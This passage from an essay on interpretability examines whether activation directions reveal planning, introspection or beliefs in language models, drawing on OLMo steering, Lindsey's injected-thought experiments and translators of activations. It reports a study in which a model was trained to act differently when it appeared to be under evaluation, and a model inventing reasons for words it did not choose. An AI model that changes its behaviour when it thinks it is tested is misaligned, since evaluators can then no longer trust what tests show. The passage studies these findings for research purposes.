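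The OLMo result is evidence that this direction can influence what happens in a story, but not that OLMo had planned the events. The researchers applied the push throughout the story, so it may have made every sentence a little more concerned with relationships, much as a request for more dialogue would affect the whole story. To support a claim about planning, they would need to change the activations at one moment, before a particular event, and find that the model altered both that event and the passages leading up to it.

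### Adding a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model can report a change in its own activations. He calculated directions for concepts, such as particular objects, by comparing the activations that different words produced. He then added one of these directions to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

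In the successful trials, the model wrote that it had noticed something and only then named the concept, so it could not have inferred this from its own words. A direction that only made the model talk about bread would not explain that early report. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an internal state can influence a model's report about that state, beyond influencing the topic of conversation. However, the ability is unreliable, since the model failed in most trials even under the best conditions.

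In another experiment, which bears more directly on intention, Lindsey put an unrelated word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word a mistake. When he also added the matching concept to the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer evidently depended on those earlier activations as well as the text. But the model had not chosen the word, so it was wrong when it said it had intended it. People's reports in Libet's experiment can be wrong in a similar way.

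Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, optional labels in computer code, when it appeared to be under evaluation. They then added a direction associated with real use to its activations, having calculated that direction from the model before this training. The model wrote fewer type hints, even when the prompt contained a sign that it was being evaluated. This test is closer to Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example than a test with "True" and "False" is, because type hints are a consequence of the supposed belief and not a statement of it. The result supports the claim that the direction influences behaviour that depends on whether the model is being tested, but it doesn't establish that the direction meets the other three conditions.

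### Translating activations into sentences

A probe tests only for what its designer chose. Other methods turn activations into ordinary language, which might reveal something that nobody had thought to look for. Barez and colleagues include two of these methods in their survey. Patchscopes copies an activation into a separate run of a model, which is prompted to describe or continue whatever the activation represents. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations, such as what instructions another model has received.

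But as with systems that turn brain activity into text, a fluent sentence may depend little on the activation. In 2025 Millicent Li and colleagues found that translators of this kind could do well on existing tests without access to the activations of the model they were supposed to describe. The answers could come from the original prompt or from what the translating model already knew. If a translator would produce a given sentence 90% of the time with the activations and 80% of the time with only the prompt, the sentence is weak evidence that it used the activations, with a Bayes factor of only about 1.1.

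A better test uses a fact that the text doesn't reveal. The model that had learned to assume its user was a woman would suit this, because a translator given only an ordinary prompt would have no reason to prefer one gender. Researchers could also give the translator activations from an unrelated prompt and see whether its description changes. If the translator passed both tests, its sentences would carry information from the activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the model's French changed from "allée" to "allé".

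### Would a state with the right role be a belief?

If researchers found a state that met all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, philosophers who define beliefs by what they do would have good reason to call it a belief, at least if the model also used it to guide a wide range of behaviour. Other philosophers think a belief must be about something in the world, and doubt that a system trained on text can refer to umbrellas or rain. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave that question aside. More accurate probes would not settle it, because the two sides could agree about every activation and every effect and still disagree about whether the state is a belief.

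Finding that a model believes something would not show that it feels anything, since a person can believe that Paris is in France while asleep and feeling nothing. Lindsey's experiments do not show that Claude feels anything either. When Claude reports an injected thought, the added activation helps to cause the report, and it would do so whether or not Claude experienced anything. Claude has also learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts, so it could describe an internal state in the language of experience, even correctly, without having the experience that a person would mean by those words.
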